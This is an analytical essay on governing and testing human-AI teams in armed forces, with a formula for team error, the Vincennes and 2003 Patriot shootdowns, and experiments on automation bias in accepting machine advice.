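# Governing and assuring human-AI interaction in military teams

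## The claim that soldiers and their AI form one system

In human-machine teaming (HMT), people and machines that run artificial intelligence (AI) share a task, and each depends on what the other does. The machine can be physical, such as a drone flying beside a piloted jet, or it can be only software. The Atlantic Council's *Battlefield Applications for HMT* (2023), a think-tank report, recommended that the US Department of Defense widen its definitions to include AI that has no physical form, such as software that helps people make decisions.

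In a fairly ordinary human-machine team, a sergeant in a brigade headquarters might watch drone footage of a road while software draws a box around every vehicle and labels it military or civilian. She accepts or rejects each label, and the accepted labels go to the officers who plan strikes. The software can process more hours of video than she can, but she knows that Thursday is market day and that local farmers drive old army trucks, neither of which is in the software's data.

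Her software is a decision-support system, which gathers, ranks or recommends options while a person formally decides. Ingvild Bode's *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) distinguishes descriptive, predictive and prescriptive uses of such systems. Labelling the vehicles is descriptive. Estimating where the column will be by nightfall would be predictive, and advising which vehicle to strike first would be prescriptive. The paper also sets out the usual terms for the person's role. A human in the loop must approve an action before it takes effect, as the sergeant does. A human on the loop supervises a process that runs by itself and may have only a limited time to veto it. With the human off the loop, the system finds and attacks targets without human involvement.

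Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. Much of the evidence comes from test and evaluation, the trials and analysis a military uses to decide whether a system performs well enough to field. Engineers might run the sergeant's software on several thousand clips whose correct labels they already know and count the mistakes. The resulting error rate doesn't measure what the sergeant does with a wrong label at four in the morning, with forty more waiting. Even testing of the software alone is falling behind. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they test it, and that formal methods and simulation can assess such systems only in part.

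Some researchers in defence policy and international relations think that this way of approving AI covers too little, because the software is only one component of the system. In their view, an armed force's rules, tests and evidence should also cover human-AI interaction, meaning everything that passes between a person and an AI system in use, including reading, accepting, questioning and overriding its output. Diplomats have already gone part of the way. Bode's *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (2025) points out that the principles of the United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons refer to the quality of human-machine interaction.

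A sociotechnical system consists of people, machines, procedures and organisation that together produce results none of them produces alone. *Military AI as Sociotechnical Systems*, published by the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the US military academy at West Point, stresses that a change in one part causes changes in the others, which then cause further changes. Suppose the sergeant catches three bad labels on Monday. On Tuesday she checks everything twice and falls behind. The planning officers complain, so on Wednesday she approves faster than she did before she found the errors. The software is the same on all three days, so testing it would not detect these changes.

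### Why approve the team and not only the tool

The proponents reach this position by different routes, and a reader could accept one and refuse another.

In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Lauren Kahn (2025), an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, argues that the main dangers of military AI come from friction within human-machine teams. She calls it a myth that the primary risks lie in the technology or its growing autonomy. Even the most autonomous capabilities, she writes, mostly operate in practice as part of such a team. Her chief example of this friction is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output even when other evidence contradicts it. She argues that the standard remedy, putting a person in front of the machine, does not reduce the risk by itself and can increase it by giving more work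 to someone already under stress.

Her best example is the catapult launch of an F/A-18 fighter from an aircraft carrier. Pilots keep their hands off the control stick during the launch because the flight computer sets the angle the jet needs to clear the deck, and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. The US Navy's flight manual tells pilots to "attempt to remain out of the loop" while watching the launch closely, though they remain responsible throughout.

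This example supports less than it seems to, because a catapult launch is a narrow physical task with a known right answer, unlike labelling a truck in grainy video. The Navy's procedure of working out what the pilot's hands should do and writing it into a manual does carry over. Kahn thinks armed forces are unusually well placed to repeat this for AI, since they control their users through testing, doctrine and training. Her claim about which risks are the *main* ones is a judgement, though, as the essay contains no count of accidents by cause.

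Bode's argument is about who is deciding, and it would hold even if the software never made a mistake. She defines agency as the capacity to make choices and act. When software sorts material before an analyst sees it, the analyst still makes a choice, but the sorting has shaped it. Bode calls this distributed agency, meaning that the capacity to decide arises in the interaction between person and machine and cannot be understood by studying them separately. E-International Relations' *AI Enabled Decisions* (2022) makes much the same point by comparing a military decision process to a recipe. Changing the process changes the decision before anyone approves it, just as swapping nutmeg for chilli changes a meal.

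Bode therefore argues that a rule requiring human approval at the last step governs too little, because earlier choices about design, data and labelling already determine much of what the system does. The person giving approval risks being "ornamental rather than meaningful", reassuring others but having little effect on the outcome, and may still take the blame. Bode also criticises the engineering habit, behind much military planning, of listing which tasks people do better and which machines do better, then assigning each task accordingly. This treats strengths as fixed. Giving a task to a machine changes the work left to the person, who may end up watching a screen for rare errors, which people do badly.

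Bode proposes that militaries place their practices on a spectrum from human to machine agency, track which way they are drifting, and decide where the drift is tolerable. A good deal of drift might be tolerable in sorting data, but much less in nominating targets. The proposal is sensible but unfinished, because Bode gives no way to measure where a practice falls on the spectrum. Two officers could place the sergeant's work at different points and be unable to settle the disagreement. Bode fairly presents the brief as an initial reflection.

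The third argument for this claim concerns trust. In *Trust in AI*, a paper from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, Christina Balis and Paul O'Neill (2022) say that "meaningful human control" no longer works as an answer to public and military unease. Definitions of the term vary, but it means roughly that people must have enough understanding, time and power to direct the use of force. Balis and O'Neill argue that more oversight of the technology will not prevent people from misusing it inadvertently. They define trust in AI as positive expectations about how the system will behave, without assuming that it has motives. These expectations depend on the user's competence, the user's general readiness to trust and the surrounding institution, as well as on the system's performance. A commander has to judge the tool's purpose, inputs, process and outputs. In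 their view, the hardest and perhaps most critical part is trust at the level of the whole organisation, which good data and interpretable models cannot supply.

Balis and O'Neill drew on existing literature and on interviews from late 2021 and early 2022, before large language models were used in targeting. They also advocate adopting AI, and their paper builds on an earlier one by QinetiQ, a defence technology company. A reader should therefore be careful with the word "trust", which can come to imply that more is better. The useful standard is calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the system is for the task and conditions at hand. Balis and O'Neill do ask for an "appropriate" level of trust, and for commanders who can challenge their artificial teammates as well as work with them.

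Zena Assaad is an engineer who studies how safe human-machine teams are and how to regulate and assure AI and other autonomous technology, according to her profile at Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy. The thesis asks armed forces to join these two concerns. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025), which she wrote with the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey, describes AI as already part of daily practice in armed conflict, across intelligence, surveillance, logistics, targeting and decision support. The question of how soldiers use these tools is therefore urgent, because an armed force that postpones it leaves it to be settled in the field.

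Sources disagree about how new the problem is. Kahn treats AI as the latest in a series of weapons technologies, from the mechanical bombsights of the Second World War to laser-guided and satellite-guided bombs, that each moved some of the operator's burden to the machine. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that AI is different. A guided bomb carries out a decision that a person has already made, whereas targeting software that fuses intelligence and nominates targets changes how people reach the decision, and existing oversight assumes that they reach it at human speed. Both sources want deliberately designed oversight, so their disagreement matters mainly for how much the armed forces can borrow from aviation. They can borrow heavily if Kahn is right, but much of what they borrow will not fit if the War on the Rocks article is right.

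A more awkward objection, published in War Room (2026), the online journal of the US Army War College, is that inserting people into systems that run at machine speed may make those systems work worse. This challenges the argument behind official enthusiasm for teaming, which is that people and machines each have abilities the other lacks, so together they have a larger set of abilities and will outperform either alone. Bode challenges the same inference out of concern for the person's judgement rather than the machine's speed. Neither objection undermines the thesis that the interaction needs governing, because if a team can do worse than its own machine, someone needs to measure the team's performance.

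### Discord, noticed and unnoticed

Discord is a mismatch between what a soldier believes, intends or expects and what the AI outputs or does, whether or not anyone notices it.

In noticed discord, the soldier objects to the software's output. For example, the software labels a truck as military, but the sergeant recognises it as a farmer's truck on its way to market and rejects the label. She could also be wrong and reject a correct label on a truck carrying ammunition. In both cases the disagreement is visible, so she can request a second drone pass or consult a colleague, and her rejection leaves a record that others can examine later.

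When the discord goes unnoticed, she has no reason to do any of this. She intends to pass on only military vehicles, but the software labels a civilian vehicle as military and she accepts the label. The software's output doesn't match her intention, but to her this looks exactly like accepting a correct label.

Part of the remedy is to change what the screen shows. Just Security's *Biases in Military AI* argues that anyone who uses an AI system must be able to gauge how much they do not know. It gives the example of an infrared satellite feed, which holds no information about colour. If colour is what distinguishes the farmer's truck from the army's, a confident label based on infrared data could lead the sergeant to accept a distinction that the sensor cannot make.

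### Counting a team's failures

A small formula shows why the accuracy of the software does not settle the performance of the team. Let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the soldier catches, and r the share of its correct outputs that the soldier wrongly rejects. The team can fail in two ways. The AI is wrong and the soldier accepts the output, which happens in a share e(1 − c) of all cases. Or the AI is right and the soldier rejects it, which happens in a share (1 − e)r. No case can be both, so the shares add:

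failure = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)r

Over-reliance means accepting wrong machine output, and it produces the failures in e(1 − c). Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring correct output, and it produces the failures in (1 − e)r. In the following example, where all figures are invented, the sergeant can choose between two programs, and each processes 10,000 vehicles.

| | More accurate software | Less accurate software |
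|---|---|---|
| AI error rate (e) | 5% | 10% |
| Share of errors she catches (c) | 10% | 70% |
| Share of correct labels she rejects (r) | 3% | 1% |
| Wrong labels she accepts | 450 | 300 |
| Correct labels she rejects | 285 | 90 |
| Team failures | 735 (7.35%) | 390 (3.9%) |

The team using the less accurate software performs better, by nearly half. Perhaps that software makes obvious mistakes, such as labelling tractors as tanks, while the more accurate program errs only on vehicles that a person would also misidentify. Or perhaps it indicates which labels are uncertain. A purchasing office that compared only the programs' error rates would buy the wrong one.

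The same figures show why few objections from the sergeant are poor evidence of safety. She objects to 790 of the less accurate software's labels, 700 of them rightly, and to 335 of the more accurate software's labels. Yet the team with the less accurate software has about half as many failures.

The formula also makes the War Room objection precise. Without the sergeant, the failure rate is e. She lowers it only if she catches more errors than she discards correct labels, which means ec must be larger than (1 − e)r. With the less accurate software, she catches 700 errors and discards 90 correct labels. With the more accurate software, she catches 50 errors and discards 285 correct labels, so the failure rate is 7.35% with her and 5% without her. The hands-off rule for the catapult launch reflects the same reasoning, since almost any interference is a mistake when the machine is nearly always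 right.

Wrongful rejection therefore deserves more attention than it usually gets. At an error rate of 5%, there are nineteen correct outputs for every wrong one, so a one-point rise in r lowers the total as much as a nineteen-point fall in c. The danger appears to be real, since a study abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reports strong evidence of aversion to algorithmic advice, especially where the risk to civilians is high.

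Better software improves the team's results if c and r stay the same and the sergeant rejects good labels less often than she misses bad ones. But c may fall as the software improves. INSS's *Losing the Loop*, from the research institute of the US National Defense University, describes a human tendency to doubt tools less and rely on them more as they become more capable. This is an opinion about human nature, not a measurement, but if it is right, an upgrade could make the team worse. Suppose engineers halve the error rate of the less accurate program, from 10% to 5%, and r remains at 1%. If the share of errors the sergeant catches falls from 70% to below 41%, the team makes more errors than it did before the upgrade.

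All this assumes that each output is plainly right or wrong and that somebody can find out which, but in war this is often impossible. It also assumes that catching an error counts as a success. That is reasonable with two labels, because rejecting one leaves the other, but much less so with a ranked list of twenty targets, where rejecting the top entry does not show what belongs there. The values of c and r are also averages, so a sergeant who catches 70% of errors overall may catch none of those that involve ambulances.

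The strongest assumption is that rejecting a correct label counts as a failure just as bad as accepting a wrong one. A wrongful rejection may take up ten minutes and another drone pass, while accepting a wrong label may kill a family. In the example, the weight given to each kind of failure doesn't affect the ranking, because the less accurate software leads to fewer of both. The weights would matter if the sergeant caught 40% of that software's errors instead of 70%. The team would then fail in 6.9% of cases, still below the 7.35% with the more accurate software, but she would accept 600 wrong labels, compared with 450 with the more accurate software. A commander who cared mainly about civilians would then choose the more accurate software, despite its higher total failure rate. Someone has to set the weights before the trials begin, and engineers cannot derive them from test data.

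Finally, the formula describes one person with one tool. Bode points out that military decisions involve many people and many systems at once, and that some of these systems feed data to each other. When the sergeant accepts a wrong label, the planning software treats it like any other input, and the officer who reads the software's recommendation doesn't have the drone footage to check it against.

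## Two air defence disasters: the Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

The planning officer who reads a recommendation without seeing the footage behind it is in a similar position to Captain Will Rogers, who commanded the American cruiser USS Vincennes in the Persian Gulf. On 3 July 1988, Rogers fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. His crew had told him it was an F-14 fighter descending towards his ship, but the aircraft was climbing, and the ship's own computers were recording the climb. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army crews operating the Patriot missile system shot down two friendly jets that the system had classified as incoming missiles.

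Patriot and Aegis, the combat system on the Vincennes, followed rules that people had written and did not use modern machine learning. One Aegis rule in force that day marked an unidentified aircraft as an assumed enemy if it was flying above 55,000 feet at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. The Airbus was flying far lower, at less than 400 knots, so the rule did not apply. An investigator can read such a rule and judge whether it was bad, which is much harder with a model trained on data. The crews' task was still similar to the sergeant's, because they had only minutes to accept or reject what was on a screen.

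### What Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

Aegis combines a ship's radar, computers and displays. Many operators on the Vincennes had a small read-out showing the altitude, speed and identification signals of the aircraft they had selected. Rogers and his senior officers relied mainly on large shared screens, which could not show altitude in real time.

The main source is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led. His team had unusually good evidence. Naval engineers used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct the flight second by second and to establish which buttons most of the operators pressed. The team compared this record with what the crew remembered.

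| Time (GMT) | Distance from ship | Aegis data | Crew reports and recollections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles | 900 ft | "Unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 nautical miles | 6,160 ft, climbing | Possible F-14 |
| 06:52 | 20 nautical miles | About 10,000 ft, climbing | Some operators later recalled a descent |
| 06:53 | 15 nautical miles | About 11,000 ft, climbing | One operator recalled 7,700 ft |
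| 06:54:05, Rogers turns the firing key | About 12 nautical miles | About 12,400 ft, climbing at 380 knots | One operator recalled 7,800 ft, descending at 445 knots |
| 06:54:43, first missile hits | 8 nautical miles | 13,500 ft | |

The Vincennes was already in a gunfight with Iranian small boats when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airlines shared with Iran's air force, which had just moved F-14s there. American orders told ships in the Gulf to treat aircraft coming from Iran as "unknown, assumed enemy", so a human operator gave the flight that label first.

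The F-14 report began when the ship's identification supervisor misreported a radio code. Military forces identify aircraft with a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), which sends a radio query that the aircraft automatically answers with a code. Throughout its flight, Flight 655 returned a type of code that any aircraft can send, but the supervisor reported a different one, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. He had also checked the airline timetable, but the flight had left 27 minutes late.

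The inquiry traced the false code to the way his equipment worked. It picked up replies from a particular distance, which the operator had to adjust by hand. He selected the airliner as it took off and left the setting alone for almost 90 seconds, so the equipment was still set to the airfield's distance as the airliner flew towards the ship. Atmospheric conditions that day could carry signals unusually far, and the reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The supervisor attributed it to the airliner and announced a possible F-14. Another operator then typed "F-14" beside the aircraft's symbol on the large screen, which showed everyone the label but not the altitude.

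One officer jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him, but nobody else disputed the label. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 nautical miles but chose to wait. Meanwhile, the airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings, and a jammed gun forced the ship into a 30-knot turn that threw books and loose equipment across the room.

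When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed reports over the ship's internal voice circuit, began calling out that it was descending. Rogers's chief adviser on air threats relayed this to him as fact. The adviser did not check the read-out in front of him, which showed that the aircraft was climbing. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire.

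Nobody noticed the discrepancy for hours. That evening the crew of the Vincennes was still reporting the aircraft as an F-14 that had been descending through 7,800 feet. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the press that the aircraft had been diving, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* later recounted. At least one operator remembered the altitude of 7,800 feet correctly but placed it at the wrong time. The airliner was at that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit it, as it fell towards the sea.

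### Why nobody caught the error

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to help explain why the testimony differed from the tapes. Drawing on their advice, he concluded that the coordinator had probably engaged in "scenario fulfillment", unconsciously distorting the data to fit his conviction that an F-14 was attacking. The specialists arrived after the hearings had closed, so their diagnosis was retrospective.

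The U.S. Department of Defense report also allows for a more mundane explanation. The distance to the aircraft was falling, and the coordinator may have read out distances that others heard as altitudes, or confused the two numbers himself. The evidence cannot establish which explanation is correct. A clearer display and stricter wording for voice reports would address a mix-up of numbers, but might do little to help someone who is already sure what the numbers mean.

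The reviewing officers disagreed about whether the altitude error was decisive in the decision to fire. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought this unlikely, because the aircraft was heading straight for a ship in combat, it ignored warnings, and it would have remained an assumed enemy even without the F-14 label. If Crowe was right, a correct altitude report might not have saved the airliner, and the more important mistake was the default that treated it as hostile. Fogarty's opinion leans the other way, since he wrote that Rogers might not have fired had he relied only on his computers.

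The crew of the frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Operators saw it climbing, two of them took it for an Iranian pilgrimage flight, and the captain judged that it was no threat to his ship. This suggests that the available data supported the right answer. But the Sides crew had an easier problem, because the aircraft was going to pass their ship and no gunboats were closing on them.

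Later accounts often misattribute the error. The Stanley Center writes that Aegis misidentified the airliner as a fighter, and that the crew trusted the system too much to challenge it. According to Crowe, nobody had ever claimed that Aegis could identify types of aircraft, and people had to make that judgement. Time's 1988 headline, *Blaming Men, Not Machines*, had the emphasis right but was also too simple, because equipment that required a manual adjustment helped produce the false code, and the main screens left out the number that mattered most.

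The inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed and that no American had been negligent, and the Secretary of Defense ordered the one administrative censure withdrawn. Fogarty worked for the general who had appointed him, and the Navy was in part judging itself, so the tapes deserve more confidence than the verdict on blame. The radar would have passed a test, and most of the watch held the required qualifications. The failure occurred when the crew read information from the displays and reported it aloud to the captain, a step that neither check covered.

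### Patriot and the misclassified jets

Patriot is a ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. Its task in 2003 was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions.

On the night of 22 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery shot it down, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. Patriot classified missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available around the world. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent because its IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, that its crew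 had no warning of. The Patriot crew's radar display then showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them.

The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training focused on generic threats and neglected the missiles Iraq actually had and how to recognise false alarms. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, since the British board thought the software would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, the same delay would have given it time to reach the battery.

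The crew also had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they spoke to headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area. They had not loaded the codes for the simpler form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor, though if the Tornado's IFF had lost power, a query using those codes might have gone unanswered too.

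The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* identifies the pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White. Far less is public about his death. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, investigated both shootings but published only a summary, without a timeline for either. The system had classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The summary describes Patriot's operating procedure as "largely automatic", with operators whom the Army had trained to trust the software. In a third incident, the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system and fired on it.

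The Board identified three shortfalls. The encrypted form of IFF "performed very poorly", as it already had in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Air defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, Patriot's procedures, displays and software suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days of war Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

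Two shootings in 41,000 sorties is one for every 20,500. But of the eleven targets in the Board's account, nine were enemy missiles and two were friendly aircraft, so nearly one in five was a mistake. When real threats are this rare, even a very low rate of false alarms can make up a large share of all alarms. A crew that had practised mainly against simulated missiles would have learned to overestimate the chance that a target was hostile. The Board nonetheless judged the missile defence a substantial success, with eight of the nine interceptions confirmed and the ninth probable, and any remedy that slowed the crews down would have put some of that success at risk.

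### Opposite errors, opposite remedies

In the terms used for the sergeant's team, the Vincennes was mainly a case of under-reliance, because officers had correct altitude data but acted on a colleague's incorrect report. The loss of the Tornado was a case of over-reliance, because the Patriot crew accepted the system's wrong classification. Advice to trust the system more might have saved Flight 655, but the Patriot crew had received that advice before they shot down the Tornado.

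This makes the Vincennes a poor example of automation bias, although writers on the subject often pair it with Patriot. It also limits what a general instruction about trust can achieve, because Rogers's adviser needed to trust the altitude figure on the Aegis displays and doubt the F-14 label beside it.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, examined Patriot as a problem of fitting people and automation together. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published his report, *Patriot Wars*, in 2017. According to CNAS, Hawley applies the lessons of earlier attempts at human-machine integration to the prudent use of automated and nearly autonomous systems. In the foreword, Paul Scharre, who directed the think tank's work on future warfare, attributes the shootings to "a complex mix of human and machine failures". Unlike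 an accident board, Hawley studied the long-term relation between operators and automation, of which the two shootings were the worst result.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. It concludes that organisations can use the same technologies differently because of their protocols, operations, doctrine, training and certification, and that choices in any of these can build automation bias into a system. It also concludes that efforts to reduce the bias can succeed, but accidents remain possible.

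The official inquiries show some of these differences. On the Vincennes, people identified aircraft, and only the captain and one other officer could authorise a launch. In a Patriot battery, the software classified the target, and the crew's training favoured accepting the result. The contrast supports CSET's claim that doctrine shapes reliance on automation, but it can't show how much, because an Army battery defending troops against missiles that arrive within minutes has reasons to automate regardless of the Army's culture. The Navy's reliance on human judgement also did not prevent the Vincennes from shooting down Flight 655.

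### Were these simply engineering faults?

A sceptic could say that bad engineering explains all of this and that talk of teams adds nothing. The Tornado supports this view most strongly. The British board concluded that a working encrypted IFF would have prevented both the classification and the shooting, so a reliable transponder would have saved two lives without any change in how the Patriot crew thought. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command also attributed the misidentification to the IFF failure and found that the crew had followed procedure.

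*Machine Failing* (2024) develops a more general version of the argument, tracing military accidents to flaws in how armed forces acquire systems and develop software. Its four case studies include the Vincennes and the 2003 Patriot shootings. It also describes an earlier Patriot failure, from the 1991 Gulf War, in which the computer lost precision in tracking missiles after running continuously for too long. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect operators to run the computer for so long without a restart.

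That engineering fault consisted of a wrong belief about what soldiers would do. The specialists could have corrected it by watching a battery at work, but tests that followed their own restart schedule would never have exposed it. The problem with the 2003 criteria was somewhat similar. The criteria were broad because they had to cover every anti-radiation missile in the world, and the Army gave them to crews whose training had not prepared them for false alarms. Either the broad criteria or the gap in training might have been tolerable on its own.

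The Tornado case also had more than one possible remedy. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* judges that automation and its speed were probably enough on their own to cause the shooting, though other systems might have prevented it. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The board named eight contributory factors, including the crew's training, the rules of engagement and the transponder. Fixing any of several would have helped, so calling the transponder *the* cause mostly reflects a preference for what is easiest to fix. That preference is often sensible, since a cockpit warning light should come before retraining every Patriot crew if it costs less.

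The engineering explanation is weaker for the Vincennes, because the radar measured the altitude correctly and the air adviser's own console could display it. Better equipment would certainly have helped, and both Fogarty and Crowe asked for some. But whether an officer under fire will look at an improved screen depends on the officer as much as the screen, so it has to be tested in a trial with people.

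### What changed, and whether it worked

The inquiries proposed changes to equipment, procedures and training.

| | After Flight 655 | After the Patriot shootings |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Allow large screens to show altitude; make IFF equipment follow the selected aircraft automatically | Fix encrypted IFF; have the Tornado warn its crew of every IFF failure; redesign Patriot's software and displays to give operators more control |
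| Procedure | Stop labelling every aircraft from Iran an assumed enemy; strengthen the post coordinating the ship's air defence; free the captain's air adviser from radio duty | Test each aircraft's IFF after take-off; set up safe return corridors; coordinate airspace planning more closely |
| Training | Include airliner flight paths in missile exercises; review the training of IFF operators | Prepare Patriot operators to oversee and control the system's main actions |

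Most of these began as recommendations, which are weak evidence that anything changed. But Crist undertook to correct the order about aircraft from Iran, and the Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that it was carrying out the British recommendations. The Defense Science Board expected Patriot to merge gradually with a successor by about 2015, and warned that the Army would have to keep upgrading its existing batteries until then. After the Board's summary appeared, SpaceNews reported that the Pentagon still had to do more to limit the risk.

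There is even less evidence that the changes worked. None of the inquiries includes a before-and-after measurement, understandably, because they were written so soon after the events. Even if the 2003 rate of one shooting per 20,500 sorties had never improved, coalition aircraft would have about a 5% chance of flying some 61,000 sorties under similar conditions without losing an aircraft to Patriot, so a shorter period without accidents would, by itself, be weak evidence of progress. Few wars involve that many flights near active batteries, and the mix of threats would differ from that of 2003.

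Exercises can produce failures much faster than wars do, and without killing anyone. Fogarty suggested flying some target drones along airliner routes near simulated enemies, which would have let the Navy count how often crews chose the wrong target. Such measurements help only if someone acts on them. Exercises had revealed the poor performance of encrypted IFF well before the invasion of Iraq, but the Patriot batteries still went to war with it.

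## Experiments on when people accept or reject machine advice

If the Navy had flown drones along airliner routes, as Fogarty suggested, the officers in charge would have known what each drone was meant to represent. Experimenters likewise know the correct answer in advance, which gives them an advantage over accident investigators. They can deliberately give someone a wrong answer, record whether she accepts it, and repeat this many times, so they can count over-reliance and under-reliance directly.

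To count how often people accept wrong advice or reject right advice, researchers need a task with a right answer, a record of each person's judgment before seeing the advice, and some advice that is wrong. Experiments with civilians have met these conditions, but recent trials with military personnel have mostly measured other things, such as how fast software produces a plan or whether a medic would hand over a decision to a machine.

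### Identifying aircraft with a teammate

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested for automation bias in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom. Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. Participants practised five times with feedback, then identified ten more aircraft, with ten or seven seconds for each and with some or all of the distinguishing features hidden.

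After most answers, participants saw a recommendation from a supposed teammate and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether they described the teammate as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether its recommendation was right.

Participants switched answers in only 23% of the rounds in which they received advice, but much of that advice agreed with their initial answer. When a question has two possible answers and the advice is randomly right half the time, it contradicts people half the time, however skilled they are. If participants rarely abandoned an answer that the teammate had just confirmed, they switched in nearly half of all disagreements.

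Horowitz and Kahn mainly studied how reliance changes with a person's background in AI. To measure this background, they combined quiz questions with questions about what participants had heard or read about AI and whether they had programmed or used AI applications. They expected a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. The estimated chance of switching after advice from an AI followed that pattern.

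| Background in AI | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

On the combined index, the rise from novice to peak is only five percentage points. The fall after the peak depends on few people, since only 25 of the 9,016 participants in the final data answered both quiz questions fully correctly. The main analysis also counts a switch from wrong to right the same as a switch from right to wrong, so it does not show whether switching was a good decision.

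An appendix addresses this last problem for participants who had done badly in practice. Among their switches that either corrected or introduced an error, the share of corrections rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased. This is the best sign in the data that knowledge of AI helps people tell good advice from bad, rather than just making them more cautious.

The survey compared different people at one moment, so it can't show how a course on AI would affect any of them, and it isn't enough to conclude that soldiers need one. If training did change people's reliance in the pattern the survey found, a short introduction might lead a sceptic to rely on the software too readily, and only a longer course would reduce that over-reliance.

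Participants who already trusted AI more than average switched noticeably more often when they read that the algorithm had completed its testing. For those with below-average trust, this description mattered less than their general opinion of AI. Publishing test results may therefore not win over the doubters in an armed force.

Horowitz and Kahn's results give some reason to doubt their argument that the public is a fair stand-in for the junior personnel who would do this job. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, or 53%, barely better than guessing. Those who got none right later switched their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got all five right. Skill changes how much people rely on the AI, and a trained operator would have more skill than these participants. Deferring to even a mediocre adviser can be sensible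 for someone who is close to guessing.

### A robot that gave random answers

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave people a task they could do reasonably well alone, along with AI advice that contained no information about the correct answer. Participants imagined they were operating a drone. They saw eight aerial photographs, each shown for 650 milliseconds and marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried and how sure they were.

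A robot then offered its opinion. It had told participants that it could process such images but might make mistakes, though it agreed or disagreed with them at random. Participants answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. They did this twelve times and never learned whether they had been right. Before the task, the experimenters showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike so that they would take it seriously.

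| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 undergraduates | 423 adults in the US |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Changed answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct answers after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants changed their missile decisions about as often. The robot disagreed in half the trials, and almost nobody changed an answer when it agreed, so over a whole session its advice lowered participants' accuracy by about 9 percentage points in the laboratory and 12 online.

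Participants did show some judgement. In the laboratory, those who kept their answers had initially been about 66% confident, compared with about 49% for those who changed them. People also changed their answers less often when their first answer was right, and less often when they had said "civilians" than when they had said "enemies". The robot's appearance made little difference. Online, participants changed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed text.

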